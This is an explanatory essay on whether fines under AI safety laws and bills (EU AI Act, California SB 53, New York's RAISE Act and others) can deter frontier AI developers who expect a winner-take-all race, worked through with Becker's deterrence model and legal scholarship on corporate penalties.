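# Can penalties deter AI developers if winning the race brings decisive advantage?

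## The argument and the ideas it depends on

Governments rely largely on penalties to make AI companies follow safety rules. Companies that break the rules pay fines, and under some proposals their staff could face criminal charges. One argument is that such penalties cannot restrain the companies closest to building transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did. If the first company to build it gains overwhelming wealth or power, any penalty that company can expect is negligible in comparison.

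Suppose a company is a frontier developer, meaning it trains some of the most capable general-purpose AI models in the world. By law it must test each new model for dangerous capabilities, such as help with making biological weapons, before putting the model to use. The test takes three months, and the managers believe a rival is about as far along as they are. They can run the test and perhaps fall behind, or skip it and perhaps pay a fine a year later. If they also believe that whoever leads in three months will lead for good, they will skip the test and treat the fine as an ordinary business expense.

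### How a penalty deters

The standard economic account of that choice comes from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker argued that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what he could get by using his time and resources in other ways. He saw no need for a special theory of the criminal mind, because criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else but different costs and benefits.

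Becker wrote the expected utility of an offence as p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y), where Y is the offender's income from the offence, counting satisfaction as well as money; f is the punishment, converted into money; p is the probability of conviction; and U is the value the offender places on an outcome. Raising either p or f lowers the expected utility. For someone indifferent to risk, the formula simplifies to the gain minus the expected penalty, p × f. Such a factory that could save $2 million by leaving out a filter, but would face a one-in-four chance of a $10 million fine, has an expected penalty of $2.5 million, so it installs the filter. If inspectors become scarce and the chance drops to one in ten, the expected penalty falls to $1 million and the factory pollutes.

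Deterrence also depends on attitudes to risk. Becker cites studies of seven kinds of felony, which found that offences usually responded more to the probability of conviction than to the size of the punishment, and he showed that this pattern implies that offenders prefer risk. People who stake billions on winning a technological race may well prefer it too. If so, a near-certain fine would deter them more than a larger but unlikely one with the same expected cost.

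Becker also observed that a state interested only in deterrence could cut offences almost at will by pushing the probability of conviction close to 1 and setting the punishment above the gain. He did not recommend this as general policy, because police, courts and prisons cost money, and past some point the extra deterrence is not worth the expense. If the argument about AI is right, the state cannot use this method at all, because no punishment can exceed the gain from transformative AI. Becker's cheapest policy for offenders who are indifferent to risk would be even less workable, because it saves on enforcement by letting the probability of conviction fall towards zero and makes up the difference with a very large punishment.

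### Prevention, and what a licence would do

Deterrence persuades a potential offender that a violation isn't worth committing, while prevention makes the violation impossible or ends it once it has begun. Becker noted in passing that prison does both, since the prospect of a sentence discourages people from offending and prisoners cannot commit offences outside while serving one. For an AI company, a fine is meant to deter and an order to stop is meant to prevent.

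The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill now before the US House of Representatives, combines penalties with prevention. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system after certain incidents. The company would face daily fines for violations, and fines ten times as high for defying an emergency order. If a company can ignore the order and pay the fine, the order is just another price, and the argument applies to it as it does to any fine. The order prevents something only if officials can enforce it against a company that refuses, for instance by having the data centre's power cut.

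A frontier AI licence is mainly meant to prevent harm. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Gregory Smith (2024), a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, described a system in which developers would register with a government body and follow prescribed practices while they train and deploy their models. He contrasted this with liability, which applies only after the harm. A licence could be required at any of three stages: assembling the computing hardware, training the model, and deploying it. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres, and OpenAI would need one to train a model in them and another to offer it to customers. The conditions might include security against theft of the model, tests for dangerous capabilities during training and before release, and monitoring afterwards. Smith warned that a rule covering only deployment would miss earlier risks,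 such as a foreign state stealing a model from an insecure data centre during training.

The closest existing model is the way the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) controls new medicines. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation: the regulator requires a firm to run tests, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. The power to refuse approval also provides some deterrence. Drug companies make more money from new products than from old ones, so even a profitable firm wants to stay on good terms with the officials who will judge its next application. But a developer that expects one race and one winner has much less reason to care about its future standing with the regulator.

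Approval regulation also depends on conditions that Carpenter and Ezell doubt frontier AI meets. A regulator can veto only products it knows about, and a drug company can hardly test or sell a medicine in secret, partly because insurers pay only for recognised treatments. A drug regulator also knows which molecule it is judging. An AI product is harder to define, several firms may share the work of developing it, and nobody can assign reliable probabilities to its possible harms.

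### The law in December 2026

No US federal law requires a developer to hold such a licence. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 on advanced AI expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements for AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026). The order does set up a voluntary arrangement, with a window for government review before release and classified benchmarks under the National Security Agency. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes this as the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment.

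The accord that Trump and six AI companies signed in late September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but companies would not break any law by missing its deadlines (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Officials met the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) on 3 December to set those deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

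Binding duties come from the states, and the lawyer Jonathan Tam (2026) lists four that impose them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation according to Baker Botts' *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, and Connecticut has adopted rules on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. As Tam describes them, these laws mostly require developers to publish, report and submit to audits, so the compulsory three-month test in the example is closer to the licensing proposals than to any of these laws.

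The European Union's AI Act is binding law. Carpenter and Ezell cite its requirement that providers check high-risk systems against standards before deployment. The EU has since delayed that requirement until December 2027 at the earliest. The Act places separate obligations on providers of the most capable general-purpose models.

Congress may yet change the American position. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or even the internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in November. As of 1 December, one of the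 bill's two authors was still rewriting it and might go ahead without the other, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

### What the winner is supposed to win

A developer weighs the penalty against the prize for winning. In its strongest form, the prize is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and in other respects "sufficient to enable [its holder] to achieve complete world domination". Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis on the forum LessWrong, quotes this definition and finds the same idea under other names in the writings of people who favour racing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote of "robust military superiority", and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote of "decisive economic and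 military advantage".

These writers mostly have states in mind, especially the United States and China. A company, by contrast, might hope for an enormous share of the world economy, but a government could take control of whatever power it had built. The argument about penalties therefore needs only the weaker assumption that the race is winner-take-all. This means the first to finish gets nearly the whole prize and the others get nearly nothing.

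The argument also concerns what developers expect. In Becker's model, an offender acts on his own estimate of gains and losses, so a company convinced that finishing first brings permanent dominance will give little weight to a fine, even if that dominance never comes. Evidence that the winner would have to share the gains restores deterrence only to the extent that managers believe it.

Governments share some of the ambition. In October Trump announced a federal task force on "super intelligence" to keep America in the lead, and said many people expect AI to matter more for human development than the industrial revolution, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). A state that wants its own companies to win has a motive to go easy on them, which makes it less likely to impose the penalties in its laws.

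### The premises and the replies to them

Set out in steps, the argument has four premises.

1. Being first to build transformative AI is worth an enormous amount.
2. Breaking the safety rule raises a developer's chance of being first.
3. The penalty has an upper limit.
4. The developer weighs only the prize and the penalty.

Therefore penalties do not deter.

In words alone the conclusion does not quite follow, because an enormous prize multiplied by a minute gain in the chance of winning may still come to less than the fine. Write V for the prize, Δp for the gain in the chance of winning, F for the penalty and q for the probability that the state imposes it (Becker's p, renamed to avoid a clash). For a developer indifferent to risk, the penalty fails to deter when

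Δp × V > q × F.

The argument depends heavily on Δp. Saving three months barely changes the chance of winning when one company leads by two years, so a modest fine might be enough to deter developers. If two companies are level and near the finish, the same three months could decide the outcome. The argument is therefore strongest in a close race near its finish, which is also when skipping a test is likely to be most dangerous.

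Critics have a reply to each premise. Some doubt that the winner would take everything. Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to impose the governments it wanted, so even a large lead in AI might fall well short of domination. If the prize is smaller, the same fine deters more. Prize-sharing, an agreement that guarantees the losers part of the winner's gains, would have a similar effect, because the difference between coming first and coming second is what tempts a developer to cheat.

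There are two answers to the claim that breaking the rule helps a developer win. The first is prevention. If the regulator halts the work of a company it catches, the company's chance of being first falls by some amount h. If a halt is as likely as a fine, cheating changes the company's chance of winning by Δp − q × h, which can be negative however large the prize. The second is an agreement between rival states. Companies often defend speed by pointing to foreign competitors. Sam Altman of OpenAI, for example, told the US Senate in 2023 that one peril of regulation was slowing American industry until China or somebody else moved ahead. If the foreign rival has to run the same test, and each side can check on the other, the three months no longer give the rival an advantage.

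A company can pay no more than it owns, and lawyers call an offender judgment-proof when the penalty exceeds that. Some lawmakers propose to get around this limit by punishing people as well as companies, since an executive can be imprisoned whatever the state of the company's finances. Becker's model suggests that the threat would be serious, because he counted lost earnings as part of the cost of a prison term, and senior people at AI companies earn a great deal. According to Crowell & Moring, Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards.

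The assumption that developers weigh only the prize and the penalty leaves out the possibility that skipping a test leads to a disaster that ruins the company along with its rivals. A passage that Mateusz quotes contrasts an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, with a "suicide race", in which both lose massively if either one finishes. Managers who believed they were in a suicide race would have a reason to run the test even if no law required it. The assumption also leaves out ordinary obedience to the law. Becker's model includes a catch-all term for influences other than conviction and punishment, such as a person's willingness to do something illegal, and he expected offences to fall as people became more law-abiding, even if p and f stayed the same.

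## Comparing current fines with the prize

The condition under which a penalty fails to deter, Δp × V > q × F, comes from comparing two expected outcomes. Let p be the developer's chance of being first if it obeys, so that obeying is worth p × V. Breaking the rule pays when

(p + Δp) × V − q × F > p × V.

Subtracting p × V from both sides gives the condition, which does not depend on the starting chance of winning. If a shortcut adds three percentage points to that chance, it is worth as much to a company with a 10 per cent chance as to one with a 90 per cent chance. The penalty has to exceed only the value of those three points, which is $30 million for a prize of $1 billion. A fine of $31 million would be enough to deter the shortcut if it were certain to be imposed.

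Strictly, V is the difference in value between winning and losing, because a company that loses keeps whatever its business is still worth. Dividing both sides by V gives the break-even gain in the chance of winning, q × F / V. A violation that adds less than this costs the developer more than it brings in.

Some violations hardly speed up a developer. Suppose a company fails to publish a safety document that the law requires. Writing it would have cost perhaps $200,000 in staff time and would not have changed the training schedule. Δp is therefore close to zero, and the fine has to outweigh only the $200,000. A $1 million fine does that whenever the company thinks the chance of paying it is better than one in five. Much of existing AI law consists of duties like this one, to which the argument about an enormous prize does not apply.

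### The maximum penalties

Of the main laws and bills, only the EU's AI Act ties the maximum fine to the size of the company. The Commission may fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*). The fine applies to providers that break the Act's rules intentionally or through negligence, withhold information, or refuse the Commission access to a model it wants to evaluate. The power took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). A month later the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*).

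The 3 per cent is a maximum. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase it. A first offence that harmed nobody would probably cost a company much less than the maximum.

California and New York set their maximum fines in dollars. California's transparency act, SB 53, caps fines at $1 million and bases the amount on the severity of the violation, according to Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026). New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026). Both laws penalise a large developer for failing to publish or send a required document, making certain misleading statements, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow its own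 safety framework.

The last item on that list applies to skipped tests. A company that promises a three-month test in its framework and then skips it breaks the law in both states. But the company wrote the promise itself and can change it. In New York, it would have to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A developer in a hurry might well prefer changing the promise to paying a fine, and in that case q is zero.

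Legislators in both states had considered larger fines. The original RAISE Act set maximums of $10 million and $30 million, and amendments cut both to a tenth, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have capped fines at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used for training for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million.

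Newer bills set fines by the day. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced RAISE Act 2.0 at the end of October, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). The trade publication PYMNTS reports maximum fines of $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, so a repeat violation lasting 30 days could cost $90 million. The bill would also require a senior officer to certify the company's filings. It would let state officials limit the computing power a developer uses for training and let the attorney general ask a court to halt dangerous activities.

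In the US Senate, Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September. Mills reports that the bill would carry penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. In early October, it had no date for a committee vote.

| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of the preceding year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Law; fining power in effect since 2 August 2026 |
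| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Law; in force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Law; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act 2.0 | $1 million a day for a first violation, $3 million a day for later ones (as reported) | Bill, introduced in October 2026 |
| US Senate, Schatz-Warner bill | $250,000 per violation per day (as reported) | Bill, introduced in September 2026 |

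The other federal proposals would set fines of similar size. A House bill from Nathaniel Moran would charge up to $2 million for failing to report an incident and treat each further day as a separate offence, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*. An earlier Warner bill would require developers to register frontier models and hand them to the National Security Agency at least 21 days before release. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* gives the fine for ignoring this as at least $100,000 a day while the model stays available. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill not passed by then. New York's legislature also begins a new term in January, so the same applies to RAISE Act 2.0.

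### A worked example

The calculations below illustrate how large the quantities are relative to one another. They are not a forecast of what any company would do.

OpenAI, for example, had annualised revenue of more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). At three per cent of that figure, the EU could fine it at most about $0.6 billion. The true maximum for 2025 is probably lower, because annualised revenue projects recent revenue over a full year, and a growing company's actual revenue for that year is smaller.

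One proxy for the prize is the valuation of about $1.4 trillion that OpenAI was reportedly seeking from investors in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). This represents a purely commercial prize and excludes military and political power.

If the Commission is certain to impose the maximum fine (q = 1), the break-even gain is $0.6 billion divided by $1.4 trillion, or about 0.04 percentage points. The fine then deters only violations that raise the company's chance of winning by less than one in 2,300.

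A company that expected winning to bring more than commercial success would value the prize more highly. If the prize were worth $100 trillion, a little less than the world economy produces in a year, the break-even gain would fall to 0.0006 percentage points, or one in 167,000.

For the other laws and bills, suppose the developer skips the three-month test, the regulator treats this as a single violation lasting 90 days, and the maximum fine is again certain. The table gives the smallest gain in the chance of winning that would make the violation worthwhile.

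| Penalty | Maximum in the example | Break-even gain, $1.4 trillion prize | Break-even gain, $100 trillion prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 167,000 |
| SB 53, or a first RAISE Act violation | $1 million | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 100 million |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 1 in 470,000 | 1 in 33 million |
| RAISE Act 2.0, first violation | $90 million | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 1.1 million |
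| RAISE Act 2.0, later violation | $270 million | 1 in 5,200 | 1 in 370,000 |
| Schatz-Warner bill | $22.5 million | 1 in 62,000 | 1 in 4.4 million |

Daily fines do much better than the fixed state maximums because they keep growing for as long as the violation continues. At $3 million a day, fines under RAISE Act 2.0 would overtake the EU maximum after 200 days. But saving time is valuable in a race. If skipping the test adds one percentage point to the chance of winning a $1.4 trillion prize, it is worth $14 billion, or about $156 million for each of the 90 days saved, which is about 50 times the daily fine.

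To deter a violation that raises a developer's chance of winning by one percentage point, a fine that is certain to be imposed has to exceed $14 billion if the prize is worth $1.4 trillion, and $1 trillion if it is worth $100 trillion. A $14 billion fine is about 70 per cent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue run rate and 23 times the EU maximum. A $1 trillion fine is 50 times the run rate, far more than the company could pay.

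### Uncertain and late fines

The regulator's position is strongest when the company is certain to be fined the maximum. If the company thinks it has an even chance of escaping the fine, q is 0.5 and the expected EU penalty is $0.3 billion. The break-even gain halves to about 0.02 percentage points. The fine needed to deter a one-point gain doubles to $28 billion for the commercial prize and $2 trillion for the larger one.

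Fines also arrive late, because under Article 101 the Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply before it decides, and the company can then go to court. If all this takes three years and managers discount future costs at 20 per cent a year, treating $1.20 due next year like $1 due today, a $0.6 billion fine counts as about $0.35 billion. The even chance of escaping reduces that to $0.17 billion, which gives a break-even gain of about 0.012 percentage points. A fine of about $48 billion would be needed to deter a one-point gain in the commercial prize.

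Delay shrinks a fine relative to the valuation, which is already in today's money. But the $100 trillion would come in the future, so a consistent manager would discount that too. If the prize were ten years away, it would be worth about $16 trillion today at the same rate, and a one-point gain would be worth $160 billion instead of $1 trillion. If the company would pay the fine long before it could collect the prize, the fine is a stronger deterrent than it looks without discounting. The fine is weakest when a company expects to win within months and pay years later, which is the situation that matters most here.

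### How far to trust the numbers

A valuation is an awkward measure of V because it averages over winning and losing. Suppose investors value a company at $1.4 trillion, give it a one-in-four chance of winning, and think it would still be worth $0.6 trillion if it lost. It would then have to be worth $3.8 trillion if it won, so V, the difference between winning and losing, is $3.2 trillion. A one-point gain in the chance of winning is worth $32 billion instead of $14 billion, and the maximum EU fine deters only gains below 0.02 percentage points.

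The error can also go the other way. If the same investors think the company would still be worth $1.3 trillion after losing, the winner's value is $1.7 trillion, V is only $0.4 trillion, and the break-even gain rises to 0.15 percentage points. We can't tell from the valuation alone which case is closer to the truth, because that depends on how much the losers of the race get to keep.

The other unknown is Δp, and it matters more. Nobody can observe it, because each race happens only once, either with the test or without it, but a simple model shows how much it can vary. Suppose two companies are level, and the gap between their finishing dates follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one year. Each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If one of them saves three months by skipping the test, its chance rises to about 60 per cent. Ten points of a $1.4 trillion prize are worth about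 $140 billion, more than 200 times the EU maximum fine. In this model, the maximum fine would deter only shortcuts that save less than about nine hours.

If the company has a two-year lead over its rival, the same three months add about one percentage point to its chance of winning, still worth some $15 billion. If the finishing dates are also more predictable, with a standard deviation of six months, the leader is almost certain to win anyway, and skipping the test adds only about 0.003 points, worth roughly $40 million. The EU maximum fine would easily deter that, as would a $90 million fine under RAISE Act 2.0, but California's $1 million maximum would not.

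So a long lead makes fines effective only if the leader is confident of keeping it. Managers who overestimate how close their rivals are will also overestimate Δp, which gives a regulator some reason to correct their estimates.

A fine based on last year's turnover also lags behind a company growing as fast as OpenAI. Its revenue was running at $6 billion a year in 2024, according to the Sherwood News report, so it more than tripled in a year. Three per cent of $6 billion is $0.18 billion, less than 1 per cent of the annual revenue rate the company had reached by the end of 2025.

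A slow investigation may partly make up for this. In EU competition cases, the Commission bases fines on turnover in the year before its decision, not the year before the offence. If it reads Article 101 of the AI Act the same way, a growing company could face a larger fine the later the decision comes. If OpenAI's revenue tripled again in 2026, to $60 billion, a decision in 2027 could bring a fine of up to $1.8 billion. That would raise the break-even gain to about 0.13 percentage points for a $1.4 trillion prize. But the prize has been growing too. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, and six months later it was reported to be seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

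The lag is worst for a developer that sells nothing until the race is over. With no turnover, it would face a maximum EU fine of €15 million. The RAISE Act's penalties of $1 million and $3 million would not apply to it, because they cover only developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. RAISE Act 2.0 would close this gap by covering frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on their models over three years, whatever their sales.

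## Why a penalty cannot simply be made as large as the prize

If existing fines are too small, a legislature could set the fine for skipping a test at $15 billion, slightly more than an extra percentage point in the chance of winning is worth when the prize is $1.4 trillion. Imposing and collecting that fine would be much harder than writing it into a statute, for reasons that economists and lawyers had mostly worked out long before anyone proposed to regulate AI.

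### What a company can pay

A company cannot lose more than it owns. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Steven Shavell (1986) gave the example of a person with $30,000 in assets who might cause an accident. That person treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one, because either would take everything he has. Shavell's corporate example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets and plans for a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility may build the plant when it ought not to, and may then spend too little on making it safe.

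Suppose an AI developer owns $50 billion, and a disaster involving its model would do $1 trillion of damage. A safety test would cut the chance of disaster from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. That is worth $10 billion to the public but only $0.5 billion to the developer, which has no more than $50 billion to lose. If the delay from testing costs it $0.8 billion, it skips the test.

That calculation assumes strict liability, under which the developer pays for a disaster however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a developer that ran the test would owe nothing. The test would then save it 2 per cent of $50 billion, or $1 billion, which is enough to make it run the test. Shavell found that the judgment-proof problem is less severe under negligence for this reason. Fines for breaking a safety rule have the same advantage, since a developer that obeys pays no fine. But this developer would still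 skip any test that cost it more than $1 billion, and in a close race a three-month delay costs far more than that.

In *No Soul to Damn* (1981), the lawyer John Coffee called the corresponding problem in criminal law the "deterrence trap". The harder an offence is to detect, the larger the fine has to be to deter it, until it exceeds what the company can pay. In his example, a company with $10 million could gain $1 million from a crime. If its chance of being caught is 8 per cent, the fine has to be $12.5 million to cancel the gain, which is more than the company has. No fine can deter it once the chance drops below 10 per cent.

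Borrowing raises the limit only a little. Coffee expected banks to be reluctant to lend to a company that had just been convicted and might face further lawsuits. Paying in instalments reduces the real cost of a fine unless the court charges high interest. Bankruptcy can lower the limit further. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) describes how the Californian utility PG&E used bankruptcy to reduce what it owed to victims while its shareholders kept a stake in the company.

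Leading AI companies are much richer than the firms in these examples, but they also have much more to gain. For a developer worth $1.4 trillion, a ten-point increase in its chance of winning a prize of the same size is worth a tenth of the company. Even a fine equal to its entire market value would not deter it if the chance of being fined were below one in ten. If its managers believe the prize is $100 trillion, the same ten points are worth $10 trillion, and that fine would cover only about a seventh of the gain. The company could not raise cash equal to its market value anyway.

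### Who bears a very large fine

Many of the people who bear the cost of a company's fine had no part in the offence. Coffee traced the cost through four groups. Shareholders lose first, then bondholders and other creditors. If the fine threatens the company's solvency, the company will probably lay off junior staff who never benefited from the offence. Where competition is weak, it may also recover some of the money by charging customers more.

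Very large penalties also put pressure on innocent companies. Coffee described a company facing a $30 million claim that has only a one-in-ten chance of succeeding. Its expected loss is $3 million, so it would be better off settling for $2.5 million. A regulator that could demand $15 billion for a skipped test could similarly pressure a developer to settle when it had run the test but kept poor records.

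Judges and prosecutors know who will suffer from a large fine, and Coffee thought this was one reason they held back. After the price-fixing conspiracy among American makers of electrical equipment in the 1950s, the average fine per company was $16,550. General Electric paid the most, $437,500, about 0.1 per cent of its profit. Between 1967 and 1970 the maximum antitrust fine was only $50,000 per count, yet the Justice Department asked for it in fewer than a third of the cases it won. In a scenario Coffee imagined, a judge proposes a severe fine, the company warns that it might have to close plants, and politicians, unions and newspapers rally to save the jobs.

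He conceded that some crimes, such as life-threatening ones, justify severe penalties despite the harm to bystanders. Dangerous AI could well be one of them. But courts also expect a punishment to fit the offence. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the US Supreme Court refused to let the government keep all of the $357,144 that a traveller had failed to declare on leaving the country, because losing the whole sum was grossly disproportional to a reporting offence. If companies have the same protection, a $15 billion fine for a skipped test that harmed nobody would be hard to defend. The regulator could reply that the gravity of the offence includes the risk the developer took. Even so, the court would consider the danger to the public, whereas deterrence depends on the developer's potential gain, which could be much larger.

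### A fine that arrives after the race

Enforcement is slow even against companies that cannot escape it. Nathan Atkinson's *Profiting from Pollution* describes a copper smelter in Arizona whose owner, ASARCO, had been breaking the Clean Air Act since 2005. ASARCO settled with the government in 2015, but the smelter did not fully comply until 2019. A race to transformative AI could be over long before a case like that ended.

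Suppose a developer expects that, if it wins, nobody will be able to make it pay. It then pays the fine only if it loses, and its expected penalty shrinks from q × F to

q × F × (1 − p − Δp).

If winning lets a developer escape the fine, and skipping the test raises its chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent, the expected fine is 60 per cent lower than if it were always collected. The more the violation helps the developer win, the smaller the expected fine. A developer that loses a winner-take-all race may also have little money left to pay it.

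A company has no army, and a government with working courts and police can seize its bank accounts and data centres. Only something close to a decisive strategic advantage would put a company completely out of the government's reach. But a winner with less power might still escape the law if the government had come to depend on it.

Boeing shows how lenient a government can be with a company it considers important. Admati and colleagues recount that Boeing made false statements to the US aviation regulator about the safety of its 737 Max, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing settled criminal charges in 2021 for $2.5 billion, but less than a tenth of that was a criminal penalty. In 2024, after the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the terms of the settlement, the company agreed to plead guilty to a felony. A year later the department replaced that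 deal with one requiring no guilty plea. The judge who let it drop the charges said he disagreed with the decision but had no power to prevent it. Boeing's importance may not be the only reason for this leniency, but a company that had just built transformative AI would matter far more to its government than Boeing does.

A fine is weakest against a catastrophe, which is the outcome the missing test mainly exists to prevent. If the test would have caught a flaw that went on to wreck the economy or kill much of the population, the company and the courts might no longer exist. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, studied rules that make companies hold enough assets or insurance before they start a dangerous activity, but no insurer could cover a loss on that scale.

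### What companies have gained from breaking the law

Fines often fall short even when the gains are modest and the courts work normally. The best direct evidence comes from Atkinson, who studied every civil case the US government had brought under the Clean Air Act against fixed sources of pollution, such as power plants and refineries. He estimated how much each company had saved by complying late, using the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) method, which compares the cost of complying on time with the cost of complying later and adds the return the company could have earned on the money in the meantime. He then subtracted the penalties.

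In 36 per cent of the cases the company profited despite the penalty, as it did in almost every large violation. ASARCO had to spend about $150 million to comply, and it paid a $4.5 million penalty and $9 million for local projects. Atkinson estimates that it still gained about $32.5 million by breaking the law. Total penalties would have had to be four or five times as large to remove the overall gains from violations (his article gives both figures).

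In every case where the violation was profitable, the EPA had the authority to impose a larger fine, and its own policy called for one. The maximum was roughly $37 million per violation per year, but no company had ever paid more than $24 million for a violation of this kind, even though many violations lasted for years. Calculations that assume an AI developer would pay the maximum fine therefore assume stricter enforcement than the EPA's record supports.

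In the other 64 per cent of cases the fine took away the gain, so penalties of this kind can work when the gain is small. But the sample includes only companies that the government caught and took to court, and companies that escaped detection paid nothing. Atkinson cites an earlier study of pollution by DuPont, in which Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales calculated that the company's toxic emissions made financial sense in advance if it thought its chance of being caught was below 19 per cent.

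Low detection rates are common. Admati and colleagues cite an estimate that only a third of frauds at large public companies are detected. At that rate, a fine would have to be three times the gain to deter, or $42 billion for a shortcut worth $14 billion.

Their own paper, revised in May 2026, presents a theoretical model of a company that chooses how much harmful but profitable activity to engage in and pays its manager a share of the profits. When a fine is too small to remove the profit, shareholders can raise the manager's share, which partly undoes the fine's effect.

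In the model, a stricter rule can also backfire. In one example, the company pays a fixed fine, worth 5 per cent of its profit, if the harmful activity exceeds a permitted level. Without the rule, it would devote 36 per cent of its resources to the activity. As the permitted level falls, the company at first cuts back to comply. Once the limit drops below 10 per cent, complying costs more than the fine, so the company pays the fine and goes back to 36 per cent. Similarly, a developer that would run a one-week test to avoid a given fine might skip a three-month test, so a limit on the fine also limits how demanding the test can be.

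Regulators often reduce fines for companies that report their own violations. Admati and colleagues show that if the chance to profit from misconduct comes only once, such discounts never reduce the harm and may increase it, because they make the violation cheaper. A final sprint to transformative AI looks like such a chance. But in their model, a report comes too late to limit the harm. A report that let the regulator halt a training run would be worth more.

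### Penalties that grow with the stakes

A fixed fine shrinks relative to the prize as the prize grows, but a penalty set as a share of the prize grows with it. The simplest such penalty is confiscating the gains. In the model of Admati and colleagues, misconduct remains worthwhile if the fine takes only part of the profit from it. Taking all of the profit removes the motive, provided detection is certain.

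In a race, nobody could tell how much of the winner's gain came from the shortcut, because it might have won anyway. The law could avoid this question by taking the whole prize from a winner that had broken the rule. Suppose that losers get nothing, which is the hardest case for the regulator, and that the state confiscates the prize with probability q. Breaking the rule is then worth (1 − q) × (p + Δp) × V, and obeying is worth p × V. The violation does not pay if

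q > Δp / (p + Δp).

If the penalty is confiscation of the prize, the chance of confiscation needed to deter a developer does not depend on the prize's value. If breaking the rules would raise a developer's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent, a one-in-six chance of confiscation is enough to cancel the gain, whether the prize is $1.4 trillion or $100 trillion.

Confiscating the prize avoids the problem that a company may be unable to pay a large enough fine, since a winner can hand over what it has won. But a court might well consider losing everything too harsh a punishment for skipping a test. The state would also have to take the prize from a winner it might no longer control, and military or political power is harder to hand over than money.

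Coffee proposed a penalty that the state could collect earlier. Under his "equity fine", a convicted company would issue new shares to a fund for crime victims, which would sell them. The court would calculate the cash fine needed for deterrence and require shares worth that amount at their price before the indictment. A company's shares are usually worth far more than the cash it can raise, so the penalty could be much larger than a cash fine. Workers and customers would be safer because the company would keep its cash. Managers would lose too, because their share options would be worth less and the sale of a large block of shares might attract a hostile bidder. Admati and colleagues mention the same idea as a way to spare people other than shareholders.

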